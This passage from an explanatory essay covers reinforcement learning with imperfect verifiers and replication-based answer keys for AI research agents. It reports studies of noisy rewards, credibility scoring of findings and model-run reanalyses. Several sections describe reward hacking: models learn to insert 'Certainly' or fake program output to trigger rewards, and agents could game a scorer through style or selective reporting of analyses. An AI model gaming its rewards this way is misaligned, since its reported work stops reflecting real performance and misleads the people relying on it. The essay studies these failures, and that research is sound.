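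The endpoint also stays the same only if nothing else acts on the model. Many trainers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that *p* then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker signal leaves more wrong answers there, however long training lasts.

### What happened in coding experiments

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and a test suite marked them. The researchers then changed some marks at random, separately for each program. They ran every setting five times, with two passes through the problems in each run, and measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on the first attempt.

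| *J* | Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs not rewarded | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts, and training with a *J* only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The experiment is much weaker evidence that noise doesn't affect the performance the model eventually reaches. When training stopped, the model trained at *J* = 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one trained with perfect rewards, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether it would have caught up.

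*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing power closes the gap. The researchers trained two even smaller models on school mathematics with artificial errors in the rewards, and had them write more answers to each question. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in computing power helped less than the one before. More answers per question aren't the same as more training steps, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but it is discouraging for a trainer who hopes to make up for a poor verifier with more computing power. In these experiments, failing to reward right answers did more damage than rewarding wrong ones, whereas Rad and colleagues found the reverse. A trainer therefore shouldn't assume that one kind of error is generally safer.

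### Noise that changes at every encounter

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports the most reassuring results. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 programs per attempt and three tests per program, and introduced errors by reversing test results. They compared four patterns of error, each at a rate of 10%. Without errors, the best score (roughly the share of tests passed on 90 other problems) was 0.900.

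| What an error reverses | Best score |
|---|---|
| One test result for one program | 0.854 |
| All test results for one program | 0.864 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 |
| All test results for all 16 programs | 0.891 |

Errors that affected the whole group did less harm than errors in single programs. If an error reverses every result in the group, it reverses every advantage, so a program that should have an advantage of 1.73 gets −1.73 instead. At an error rate of 20%, this happens to one group in five, so on average 60% of the correct advantage remains. Errors in single programs change which programs look better than others, which can distort the comparison less predictably. Most of these error patterns had only two training runs, so the differences between them are uncertain.

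The researchers tried more error rates with the last pattern. Averaged over two late evaluations, the score stayed within 1 point of error-free training at rates up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. The best scores show a similar pattern and a sharp drop from 40%:

| Groups with reversed results | Change in best score, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
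| 30% | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

The intervals are wide because each rate had only three to six runs. For the late evaluations, the interval at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. It covers only differences between training runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, the model scored 0.600 with correct rewards and 0.603 with rewards reversed in 30% of groups, but each score came from a single run.

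Results were worse when a language model judged whether the programs would pass, which is closer to how trainers grade research. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, performance then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller judge also approved more incorrect programs.

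The paper's title overstates what these experiments show about literature-based rewards. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". By the late evaluations, the model had been trained on each problem about 33 times. At an error rate of 20%, the reward for a typical problem was correct about 26 times and reversed about 7 times, so correct rewards outnumbered reversed ones on practically every problem. If the errors had stayed on the same fifth of the problems throughout, the rewards for those problems would have been reversed all 33 times.

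### Answer keys that stay wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that persist. Earlier researchers had reported that models learn mathematics nearly as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang checked one of the data sets behind this claim and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct, sometimes because a problem had several valid answers and the original key listed only one.

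Zhu and Kang removed those and kept 12,769 problems whose wrong answer keys were all mistakes the model itself had made. A model trained only on these scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three sets of mathematics problems than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less harm (a loss of about 1.5 points when 10% were wrong), but Zhu and Kang found no share that was harmless.

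They also studied human errors. In 600 examples of turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected 372 faulty ones (62%). Five larger models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on the corrected ones. A literature in which two-fifths of the answer keys are wrong is closer to this experiment than to the first, where the loss was 1.5 points and "destructive" is a strong word for it.

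The formula for *J* shows why wrong answer keys in mathematics don't do even more damage. If the key gives 17 for a problem whose right answer is 12, the model gets no reward for 12, and gets one for a wrong answer only if that answer is 17. If a quarter of its wrong answers are 17, *J* for that problem is −0.25. If it never answers 17, *J* is 0, every answer scores zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

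*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" otherwise. The keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment came from the model's own mistakes, so many of them were active. The model received 149% more reward on these keys than on correct ones because they rewarded what it already tended to write.

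The extreme case is a yes-or-no question with a wrong answer key. The key always rewards the one wrong answer and never the right one. If a paper wrongly reports that the invented training programme works, *J* is −1 every time that question comes up.

Correct answer keys for some questions may partly protect a model from wrong keys for others. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 800 mathematics problems, half of which had wrong keys. At first, its accuracy rose about as fast on those problems as on the rest, because what it learned from the problems with correct keys carried over. Later, its accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind.

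Yang and colleagues use the early phase to correct the answer keys. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes more frequent, that answer replaces the key. Across error rates from 10% to 90%, this raised average mathematics scores by 3.6 points for inactive wrong keys and 3.9 for active ones. The proof that the method works assumes that the model initially favours the right answer over the wrong key. This assumption is risky for published findings because a model trained on the papers that contain an error may favour the same wrong answer, and the method would then leave the wrong key in place.

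Nearly all of this research uses Qwen models, including 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. Models from two other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. *J* is 0 for random rewards, so the theory predicts no systematic gain, and researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. It may have seen the test problems before. The exact losses reported for Qwen models in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to other models and subjects.

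### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows how often the verifier errs, the rewards can be adjusted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The first, called backward correction, replaces each reward *r* with

(*r* − FP) / *J*.

If FN is 20% and FP is 10%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The trainer has to apply the correction after GRPO computes the advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. When *J* is small, dividing by it produces very large rewards and makes training unstable.

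The second method, forward correction, changes the weight of each answer in training and needs only the false-negative rate. To estimate that rate, a small language model rechecks some answers that a simple rule rejected, such as 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised a score by 10.8 points, from 20.4 to 31.2, when the errors were artificial and depended on the answer's format, but the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes a related method that first estimates how often rewards are flipped.

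These methods assume a single error rate for all right answers and a single error rate for all wrong ones. Zhu and Kang tested forward correction on problems of which half had wrong keys, and supplied the true error rate, which a trainer wouldn't normally know. It did no better than ordinary GRPO. The error rate doesn't identify which keys are wrong, so the model still gets the same wrong rewards each time one of those problems appears.

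### One average, two opposite lessons

The key built from 1,000 claims has a *J* of 0.13, which is the average of two very different values. For claims with a real effect, *J* is +0.92, because the key nearly always rewards the right answer, "yes". For claims with no effect, *J* is −0.66, because the key usually rewards "yes" there too. The theory seems to predict slow progress towards the truth if it is applied only to the average, because 0.13 is above zero.

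Both lessons push the model towards "yes", even if it can tell the two groups apart perfectly. A trainer who estimated only the average *J* would miss this.

Balancing the key, as in the earlier example, changes the two values to +0.46 for claims with an effect and +0.28 for claims without one, so the right answer now gets a higher reward than the wrong one in both groups.

Backward correction would have much the same effect. With the error rates of the unbalanced key, the corrected rewards make each null finding count about eight times as much as each positive one. If 69% of the positive claims are true instead of 55%, the ratio is about seven, so a rough estimate of that percentage is enough for a trainer to see roughly how much more weight null findings should get. The drawback is that the model would learn about nonexistent effects from 104 papers, 21 of which missed a real effect. The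 model could also still memorise the false keys one by one.

### Habits learned from one-sided errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) provides the best evidence that consistent errors in rewards can teach a model a general habit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a new problem at every step so that the models couldn't memorise answers. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors in the rewards mostly delayed this improvement.

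Errors that the models could learn to trigger did more damage. In one experiment the verifier rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. In another it rewarded any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell to nearly zero as the model learned to write what looked like program code followed by an invented result. The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, since a trigger can be rare at the start and then spread. They depended more on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether the behaviour that came with it helped or hurt.

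An agent rewarded for matching published findings can trigger this kind of error by answering "yes", which it already does often, or by trying ten analyses and reporting the best one.

In another experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off early. They then had it accept the exact answer and errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, yet the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed them consistently in one direction, as answer keys with inflated effect sizes also do.

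Using a correct verifier for one training step in ten rescued most of the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing run needed it every second step. In principle, a trainer could do the same by mixing in questions that large replications have settled. However, the arithmetic models could satisfy both verifiers by writing "Certainly" and also giving the right answer. An agent can't answer both "yes" and "no", so it would probably need a larger share of settled questions.

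### Separating memorised errors from a general habit

A wrong key can therefore do two kinds of harm. The model may memorise that one programme raises test scores, which matters only when someone asks about that programme. Or it may learn to expect that programmes work, which would affect its judgement of every new hypothesis. Zhu and Kang's experiment provides little evidence about the second kind because their wrong keys, unlike published findings, had no common direction that a model could apply to new problems.

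No experiment covered here measures this habit in an agent trained on published findings, but a fairly simple one could. A researcher would simulate a scientific field in which the truth about every claim is known, generate studies, and "publish" mostly the significant ones. Three copies of a model would then train on the same claims with different keys:

1. The first copy gets the published results. As in the 1,000 claims, about 42% of the keys are wrong, and nearly all of the wrong ones say "yes".
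2. The second copy gets keys of which 42% are also wrong, but chosen at random, so the errors go in both directions.
3. The third copy gets the truth.

The first two copies would have equally accurate answer keys that differ only in the pattern of their errors. If the theory is right, the second copy should slowly learn to recognise real effects in new claims, because the right answer earns more reward in both groups, while the first should increasingly answer "yes" to every claim.

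To separate the two kinds of harm, the researcher would compare the model's answers on false claims from the training set with its answers on similar false claims it had never seen. Suppose the first copy answered "yes" to 55% of each set before training, and to 95% of the trained claims and 60% of the new ones afterwards. The 5-point rise on new claims reflects a general habit of answering "yes", and the other 35 points of the 40-point rise on trained claims come from memorisation. The habit looks minor in this example, but it would apply to every question the agent answered.

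A simulation can't show how large the habit would be in real research. To measure that, the researcher could use the clinical-trial forecasting test that *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes for detecting bias from training text. Running the test before and after reinforcement learning, on trials that finished too recently to be in the training text, would show how much the rewards had added to that bias.

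The proposal's main measure is how well the model ranks successful trials above failed ones. That ranking wouldn't change if training raised every forecast by the same amount, but the average forecast would. If 40% of the trials succeeded and the model's average forecast rose from 45% to 60% during training, the rewards would have made its forecasts more optimistic, even if its ranking was as good as before.

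## Scoring findings by how likely they are to replicate

The easiest remedy for wrong answer keys is to guess in advance which ones are wrong. A credibility score is an estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a claim will replicate. A trainer can use it to drop doubtful claims, give them less weight, or replace a yes-or-no key with a probability.

The usual measure of such scores is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better. For a score of 0.3, the squared gap is 0.09 if the claim fails to replicate and 0.49 if it replicates. Giving every claim a score of 0.5 results in a Brier score of 0.25.

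### Forecasts by people

Two groups collected human forecasts for SCORE. The repliCATS project used a form of structured group deliberation that *repliCATS-SCORE* calls the IDEA protocol. Each member of a small group reads a paper and privately estimates the probability that its claim will replicate. The group then discusses its reasons, everyone estimates again, and a formula combines the results.

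The other group, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates. Suppose a contract on the invented training programme pays $1 and costs 45 cents. Someone who thinks the study has a 60% chance of replicating expects to gain 15 cents by buying one, and buying pushes the price up. The organisers read the final price as the probability that the study would replicate.

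Prediction market prices tend to overestimate how many findings will replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave researchers $50 each to trade over two weeks on whether 28 well-known psychology experiments would replicate. The average price implied that 70% would replicate, but 57% did. Earlier markets had overestimated the rate by 14 percentage points.

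People can rank studies by how likely they are to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet in a market on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. They then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the 12 highest-priced experiments replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced.

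The SCORE forecasts covered 3,000 papers, but *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) could check them against only 37 replications. By their best measures, Replication Markets was right 76% of the time (28 of 37) and repliCATS 78% (29 of 37). (The press release swaps these two percentages.) Their median figures were lower, at 73% and 68%. The rough 95% interval for the 78% result is 63% to 89%. Given one claim that replicated and one that failed, both methods typically gave the higher score to the one that replicated about 76% of the time.

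### Early success with software

Human forecasts are too slow and expensive for millions of papers, so researchers have tried to automate them. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, trained a model on the text of papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate. On papers it hadn't seen, its predictions were right 65% to 78% of the time, about as often as those of prediction markets. It did better when trained on the papers' words than on their reported statistics.

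The same researchers later scored 14,126 psychology papers with a similar model. The model converts each paper into numbers based on its words and how those words are used elsewhere, then learns which patterns are more common in papers that replicated. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, tried to reproduce that work. They found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training papers. Duplicates can make a model look more accurate than it is, because it may be tested on a paper it was trained on. After they removed the duplicates and tuned the model, its accuracy was 70%, compared with the 68% originally reported.

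A third type of system is a prediction market in which all the traders are programs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that represents each paper by 41 features, including its p-values, authors, journal and funding. Each trader stands for a past paper with a known replication outcome. If that paper replicated, the trader buys "will replicate" contracts on new papers that resemble it, and if it didn't, the trader bets against them. In training, traders that make money produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

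Penn State's *Scientists tap AI betting agents to help solve research reproducibility concerns* reported about 90% accuracy for an early version. But the market scored only 68 of the 192 papers, presumably because the others were too unfamiliar to its AI traders, so a trainer who needs a score for every claim can't count on 90% accuracy.

### Weaker results on new claims

SCORE tested three automated systems: a market of software traders and two that analysed the features and arguments of papers. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores roughly matched the spread of human judgments but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that didn't. One likely reason is that replication outcomes were scarce, so the researchers designed the systems to predict expert judgments instead. A system can match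 the overall pattern of those judgments without learning which papers are weak.

Training on actual outcomes didn't solve the problem for Chakravorti and colleagues. They trained software traders on 402 replications and tested them on 30 SCORE claims. All 30 final prices were between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that every claim would replicate, and 17 did. The published prices give a Brier score of 0.249. When researchers traded alongside the software, the score was 0.246 and 16 of the 30 predictions were correct. They conclude that these mixed markets mostly match or outperform software alone, but with five claims per discipline, the differences could easily be chance.

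Before adopting a complicated system, a trainer should check how well p-values alone predict replication. Twardy, who led Replication Markets, notes (2021) that prediction markets were right about 73% of 103 earlier replications and that a simple model based on p-values did nearly as well. But in *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (Kellogg Insight, 2023), Uzzi says the numbers in papers were "basically uncorrelated with replication". This disagreement is a good reason to test the simple model on the field in question.

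### The three rounds of a public competition

The Center for Open Science has since run a competition to predict replications, and published the first results in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). The outcomes weren't public, so neither the teams nor their models could look them up.

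| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with a replication result | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, all claims | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate, top fifth of scores | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of scores | | 33% | 29% |

In round 1, every team scored better than random numbers but worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, which scores 0.25. The organisers then released the outcomes as training data, and in round 2 every team beat 0.25. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. Round 3 drew its claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and only about half the teams beat 0.25.

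This pattern suggests that the models learn what distinguishes good from bad papers within one collection, and that some of what they learn doesn't carry over to another. The round 1 training data came from older replication projects and gave the teams almost no advantage on SCORE's claims, whereas 132 examples from SCORE itself helped a great deal. But new teams also joined, and returning teams had time to improve their methods.

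The figures also overstate the teams' performance, because the organisers used each team's best set of predictions, as judged after the outcomes were known. A trainer has to choose a model before knowing the outcomes. In August 2026 the Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, but it had apparently not appeared by early December.

### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score combines three quantities, and separating them explains most of what went wrong in round 3. If claims are grouped so that every claim in a group has the same score, then

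Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution.

- Uncertainty is *R*(1 − *R*), where *R* is the overall replication rate. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the claims replicate.
- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's score and its actual replication rate. It is zero if claims with a score of 0.7 replicate 70% of the time.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's replication rate and *R*. It is large if high-scoring claims replicate much more often than low-scoring ones.

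Someone who assigns the correct base rate to every claim is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Uncertainty was nearly the same in all three rounds, so it can't explain the differences between them.

A simplified version of round 2 has three groups. The top fifth replicates 78% of the time and the bottom fifth 33%. Since the overall rate is 55%, the middle three-fifths must replicate about 55% of the time. The resolution is 0.020. If the scores were exactly 0.78, 0.55 and 0.33, miscalibration would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.227.

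Suppose a model gives those same scores to the claims in round 3, where the three groups actually replicate 61%, 47% and 29% of the time. Resolution falls to 0.010 because the gap between the top and bottom groups is 32 points instead of 45, and its square is about half as large. Miscalibration rises from zero to 0.010. The Brier score becomes 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5.

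The Center for Open Science thinks calibration probably mattered more than resolution in the real results. Teams had learned from claims that replicated more than half the time, so their scores may have been about ten points too high for the new claims. The confident predictions were furthest off. But with only 41 claims, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 46% and 55%.

A trainer who knows the new field's base rate can correct part of this error. The standard method converts each score to odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. A drop in the base rate from 55% to 46% multiplies the odds by 0.70, which lowers a score of 0.78 to 0.71 and a score of 0.33 to 0.26. In the simplified example, this removes three-quarters of the miscalibration and lowers the Brier score to 0.240. The correction can't restore the lost resolution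 because it doesn't change the order of the claims.

After round 2, the Center for Open Science set 0.20 as the level models would need to reach consistently to be useful for evaluating research. A model could reach 0.20 by splitting claims into two equal groups that replicated about 72% and 28% of the time, and giving each claim its group's rate as its predicted chance of replicating.

No model could reach a Brier score of zero, because replication outcomes are unreliable. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reports that, for typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to decide whether the replication succeeded. By the formula used earlier for SCORE's truth share, someone who knew whether each claim was true, but not how its replication would turn out, would still have a Brier score of about 0.06 if the replications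 had 90% power and 0.15 if they had 70%. A poor score can therefore understate how well a model distinguishes true claims from false ones.

### Filtering claims by score

The simplest use of a score is to drop the lowest-scoring claims. The table applies the rates from rounds 2 and 3 to 1,000 positive claims.

| Claims the trainer keeps | Number kept | Share that would replicate | Replicable claims lost |
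|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2: all | 1,000 | 55% | 0 |
| Round 2: all but the bottom fifth | 800 | 60% | 66 |
| Round 2: only the top fifth | 200 | 78% | 394 |
| Round 3: all | 1,000 | 46% | 0 |
| Round 3: all but the bottom fifth | 800 | 50% | 58 |
| Round 3: only the top fifth | 200 | 61% | 338 |

Dropping the lowest-scoring fifth of findings improves the answer key by only four or five points. A strict filter improves it more, but it discards more than 70% of the claims that would have replicated, and between 22% and 39% of the claims it keeps would still fail to replicate.

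The errors that remain after filtering are also all false positives, because all 1,000 claims are positive and the answer key for each one kept is "yes". Filtering therefore makes sense mainly when a trainer has far more claims than needed and can balance the remaining ones with null results.

### Weights and probabilities

Weighting keeps every claim but gives doubtful ones less influence on training. If each of the 1,000 claims counts in proportion to its score (0.78, 0.55 or 0.33), replicable claims make up 59% of the weight in round 2 and 49% in round 3. This is a slightly smaller gain than the trainer gets by dropping the bottom fifth. Since all the weights are positive, training still pushes the agent towards "yes" on every claim.

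A better weight is 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the probability that a claim replicates. This is the probability that "yes" is right, *s*, minus the probability that "no" is right, 1 − *s*. Claims in the top group then get a weight of +0.56, those in the middle +0.09 and those in the bottom group −0.34, so training rewards "no" for the bottom group. As with backward correction, the trainer has to apply these weights after GRPO computes the advantages.

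A weakness of this method is that the sign of a weight depends on the base rate. In round 3 the middle group replicated 47% of the time, so its weight should have been −0.07 instead of +0.09. A trainer who reused the round 2 scores would push the agent slightly in the wrong direction on three-fifths of the claims.

Asking the agent for a probability avoids this abrupt change from "yes" to "no". The agent states the probability *q* that a claim will replicate, and its reward is

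1 − (*q* − *s*)²,

which is highest when *q* equals the credibility score. For a claim with a score of 0.33, an agent that says 100% earns 0.55 and one that says 33% earns 1. If a replication exists, the trainer can put its outcome, 1 or 0, in place of *s*.

The next table shows the Brier score an agent would get against real replications if it learned each kind of key perfectly.

| What the agent learns to say about the positive claims | Round 2 | Round 3 |
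|---|---|---|
| 100% for every claim, as from a yes-or-no key | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The field's own replication rate for every claim | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 78%, 55% or 33%, by score | 0.227 | 0.248 |
| The same scores, adjusted to the field's replication rate | 0.227 | 0.240 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing "yes" with a probability near one half, which needs no scoring model. The individual scores add 0.02 in round 2 and, without the adjustment, nothing in round 3. A trainer should therefore first estimate the field's replication rate and use it as the answer key for every untested claim. Scores for individual claims are worth adding only if they predict the results of replications in the same field better than that rate does.

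However, an agent trained only on a score that is the same for every finding won't learn to tell strong papers from weak ones. Even a modestly accurate score gives it some reason to look at the evidence.

### What the scores may be measuring

A model's scores can be accurate on average and still depend on how a paper is written. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos compared the text model's scores for 100 papers with 220 features of the papers' language, such as the number of nouns. Seventy-five features were significantly correlated with the scores, compared with about 11 expected by chance, and five remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Papers that named more people, places and organisations scored lower (r = −0.45). Some of these features may go along with better research, but removing names from a paper doesn't make its findings more likely to replicate.

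Prestige could enter the scores in the same way. The software traders' 41 features include author characteristics and measures of the journal's standing. If famous researchers' findings happened to replicate more often in the training data, an unknown researcher's equally good study would get a lower score. The psychology scores seem to have avoided this, since Uzzi's team found that a first author's seniority or institution made no apparent difference.

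General-purpose language models may score a paper partly on how its authors promote it. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) searched the abstracts of 99,245 articles for 282 phrases that claim novelty. ChatGPT gave higher quality scores to the abstracts that contained them, especially for originality. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that research described as new may be newer, and quality isn't the same as replicability. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi found no evidence that words such as "remarkable" biased their own model. A trainer can test any scorer by adding only such a phrase to an abstract and seeing whether the score changes.

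Automated checks for errors in papers can also mislead a scorer. The GRIM test, for example, looks for averages that are arithmetically impossible. If 20 people each answer one question with a whole number, the average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. If each person answers three questions, there are 60 answers, and a total of 208 gives an average of 3.47. Hussey, Jung and Cummins (2026), in *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy*, asked developers at a meeting how their tools handled multiple questions. Of the at least five individuals or groups using the test, only one had allowed for them. The other tools are likely to flag sound papers.

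### Losing the surprising findings

A filter is likely to remove a disproportionate share of surprising claims. Uzzi's team found that the papers with the most media coverage had the lowest predicted replicability, and Uzzi suggests that surprising results attract coverage and are also less likely to hold up. Surprise is a reasonable basis for doubt, but in both of the later rounds about three in ten of the lowest-scoring claims replicated. An agent has the most to learn from the ones that replicated, because it would otherwise have guessed wrong about them. If a filter removes them, the true findings that remain will mostly be ones an informed reader would have expected.

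A filter can also change which kinds of evidence the agent sees. The psychology model gave experiments an average replication probability of about 39%, compared with 50% for other studies. Keeping only high-scoring studies would therefore remove a larger share of the experiments than of the other studies, even though random assignment is the best protection against mistaking a correlation for a cause.

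It is therefore safer to lower the confidence assigned to a claim in the answer key than to delete the claim. A trainer with money for replications could spend it on low-scoring claims that would matter if true, since a successful replication would change the key most for those claims.

### Rewarding an agent with the score

The scores discussed so far apply to published claims, which the agent can't alter. The agent can copy the scorer's mistakes, but it can't raise a score by writing differently. It could do so if the trainer used the scorer to reward findings that the agent writes up itself.

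Suppose the agent runs one analysis and writes eight reports of it. All eight have the same data and result, so any difference in their scores comes from the writing. GRPO compares the reports with each other, so it can reinforce only style. If the scorer has learned that papers with fewer names replicate more often, the agent will learn to leave out names.

If the eight attempts use different analyses, the agent can raise its score in a more harmful way. A scorer that rewards small p-values will favor whichever analysis produced the smallest, which encourages the same selective reporting as rewarding the agent for matching the paper. P-values predicted replication in published papers partly because researchers hadn't chosen their analyses to raise this score. Once an agent does, p-values no longer predict replication in the same way, and a scorer trained on past papers can't detect the change.

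Human authors could do the same. Uzzi recommends that researchers run a paper through the model before submitting it to find things to correct. That helps if they respond to a low score by collecting more data, but does harm if they only rewrite the text.

A trainer can reduce the problem by scoring the agent's plan before the agent sees any data, and by basing the score only on features that make research more reliable, such as planned sample size and commitment to one analysis. The agent then has to plan a better study to raise its score.

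## Rerunning and reanalysing the original data

A credibility score is a guess made without using the paper's data. If the data are available, an agent can repeat the published analysis to test whether the result is reproducible, then try other reasonable analyses to test whether it is robust. Both checks are usually much cheaper than a new study, but neither adds new observations.

### How often people get the same result

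Miske and colleagues (2026) report SCORE's reproducibility tests in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. According to the Center for Open Science, data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers assessed. The researchers tested 143 papers, of which 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely. Papers that reproduced at least approximately therefore make up about 18% of the 600. Most of the others were not tested, so it is unknown whether they would reproduce.

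The results depended heavily on how much the original researchers had shared:

| What the checkers worked from | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Data rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

Someone who rebuilds a dataset from census records has to guess which people the original team left out and how it coded the answers, so the low rates in the second row partly reflect missing instructions. Zimmer reports that even with the original code, about 9% of SCORE's reruns gave completely different results.

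In *Investigating the analytic robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 papers. Of the reanalyses, 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect and 57% within 0.20. For the invented study, with its r of 0.25, the 0.05 range would run from about 0.23 to 0.27 and the 0.20 range from about 0.16 to 0.34. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. The share of papers on which every analyst reached the original conclusion can't be higher than 74% and is probably much lower.

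In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined 110 economics and political science papers. More than 85% were reproducible, and 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and in the same direction under robustness checks. The reproducibility rate is higher than SCORE's, probably because researchers in these fields share their data more often. But about 25% of the papers contained a non-trivial coding error. These shares add up to 110%, so at least one paper in ten was reproducible despite having such an error.

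### Agents as reanalysts

In June 2026, *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* tested whether a language model could do this work. For each of 180 SCORE papers, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, one claim from it and a dataset. The model wrote and ran its own code five times per paper, and was told to calculate the result from the data rather than reuse the printed statistics. It produced a usable effect size for 169 papers. For those, it reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases and came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24%.

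The 24% is low partly because of the sample. Where the original data were unavailable, the model worked with data from a replication, and even a perfect analyst shouldn't expect to recover the original effect from different data. A fairer test comes from 82 papers that human analysts had also reanalysed, most of which had their original data:

| Agreement with the original paper | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
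|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

This doesn't mean the model was more accurate. The human reanalysts could choose whichever analysis they thought best, while the researchers had told the model to test the paper's own claim. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the reanalysts', and the researchers acknowledge that the model may simply have stayed closer to the paper. It matched the original effect about as often with only the abstract (22%) as with the full text (24%), so following the methods section closely can't explain much of the agreement.

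In every version, though, the model knew which claim it was testing, and an agent that knows the expected answer may choose an analysis that gives it. Prompting the model to support the claim or to be sceptical of it changed the share of close matches by only 4 percentage points, which counts against this worry.

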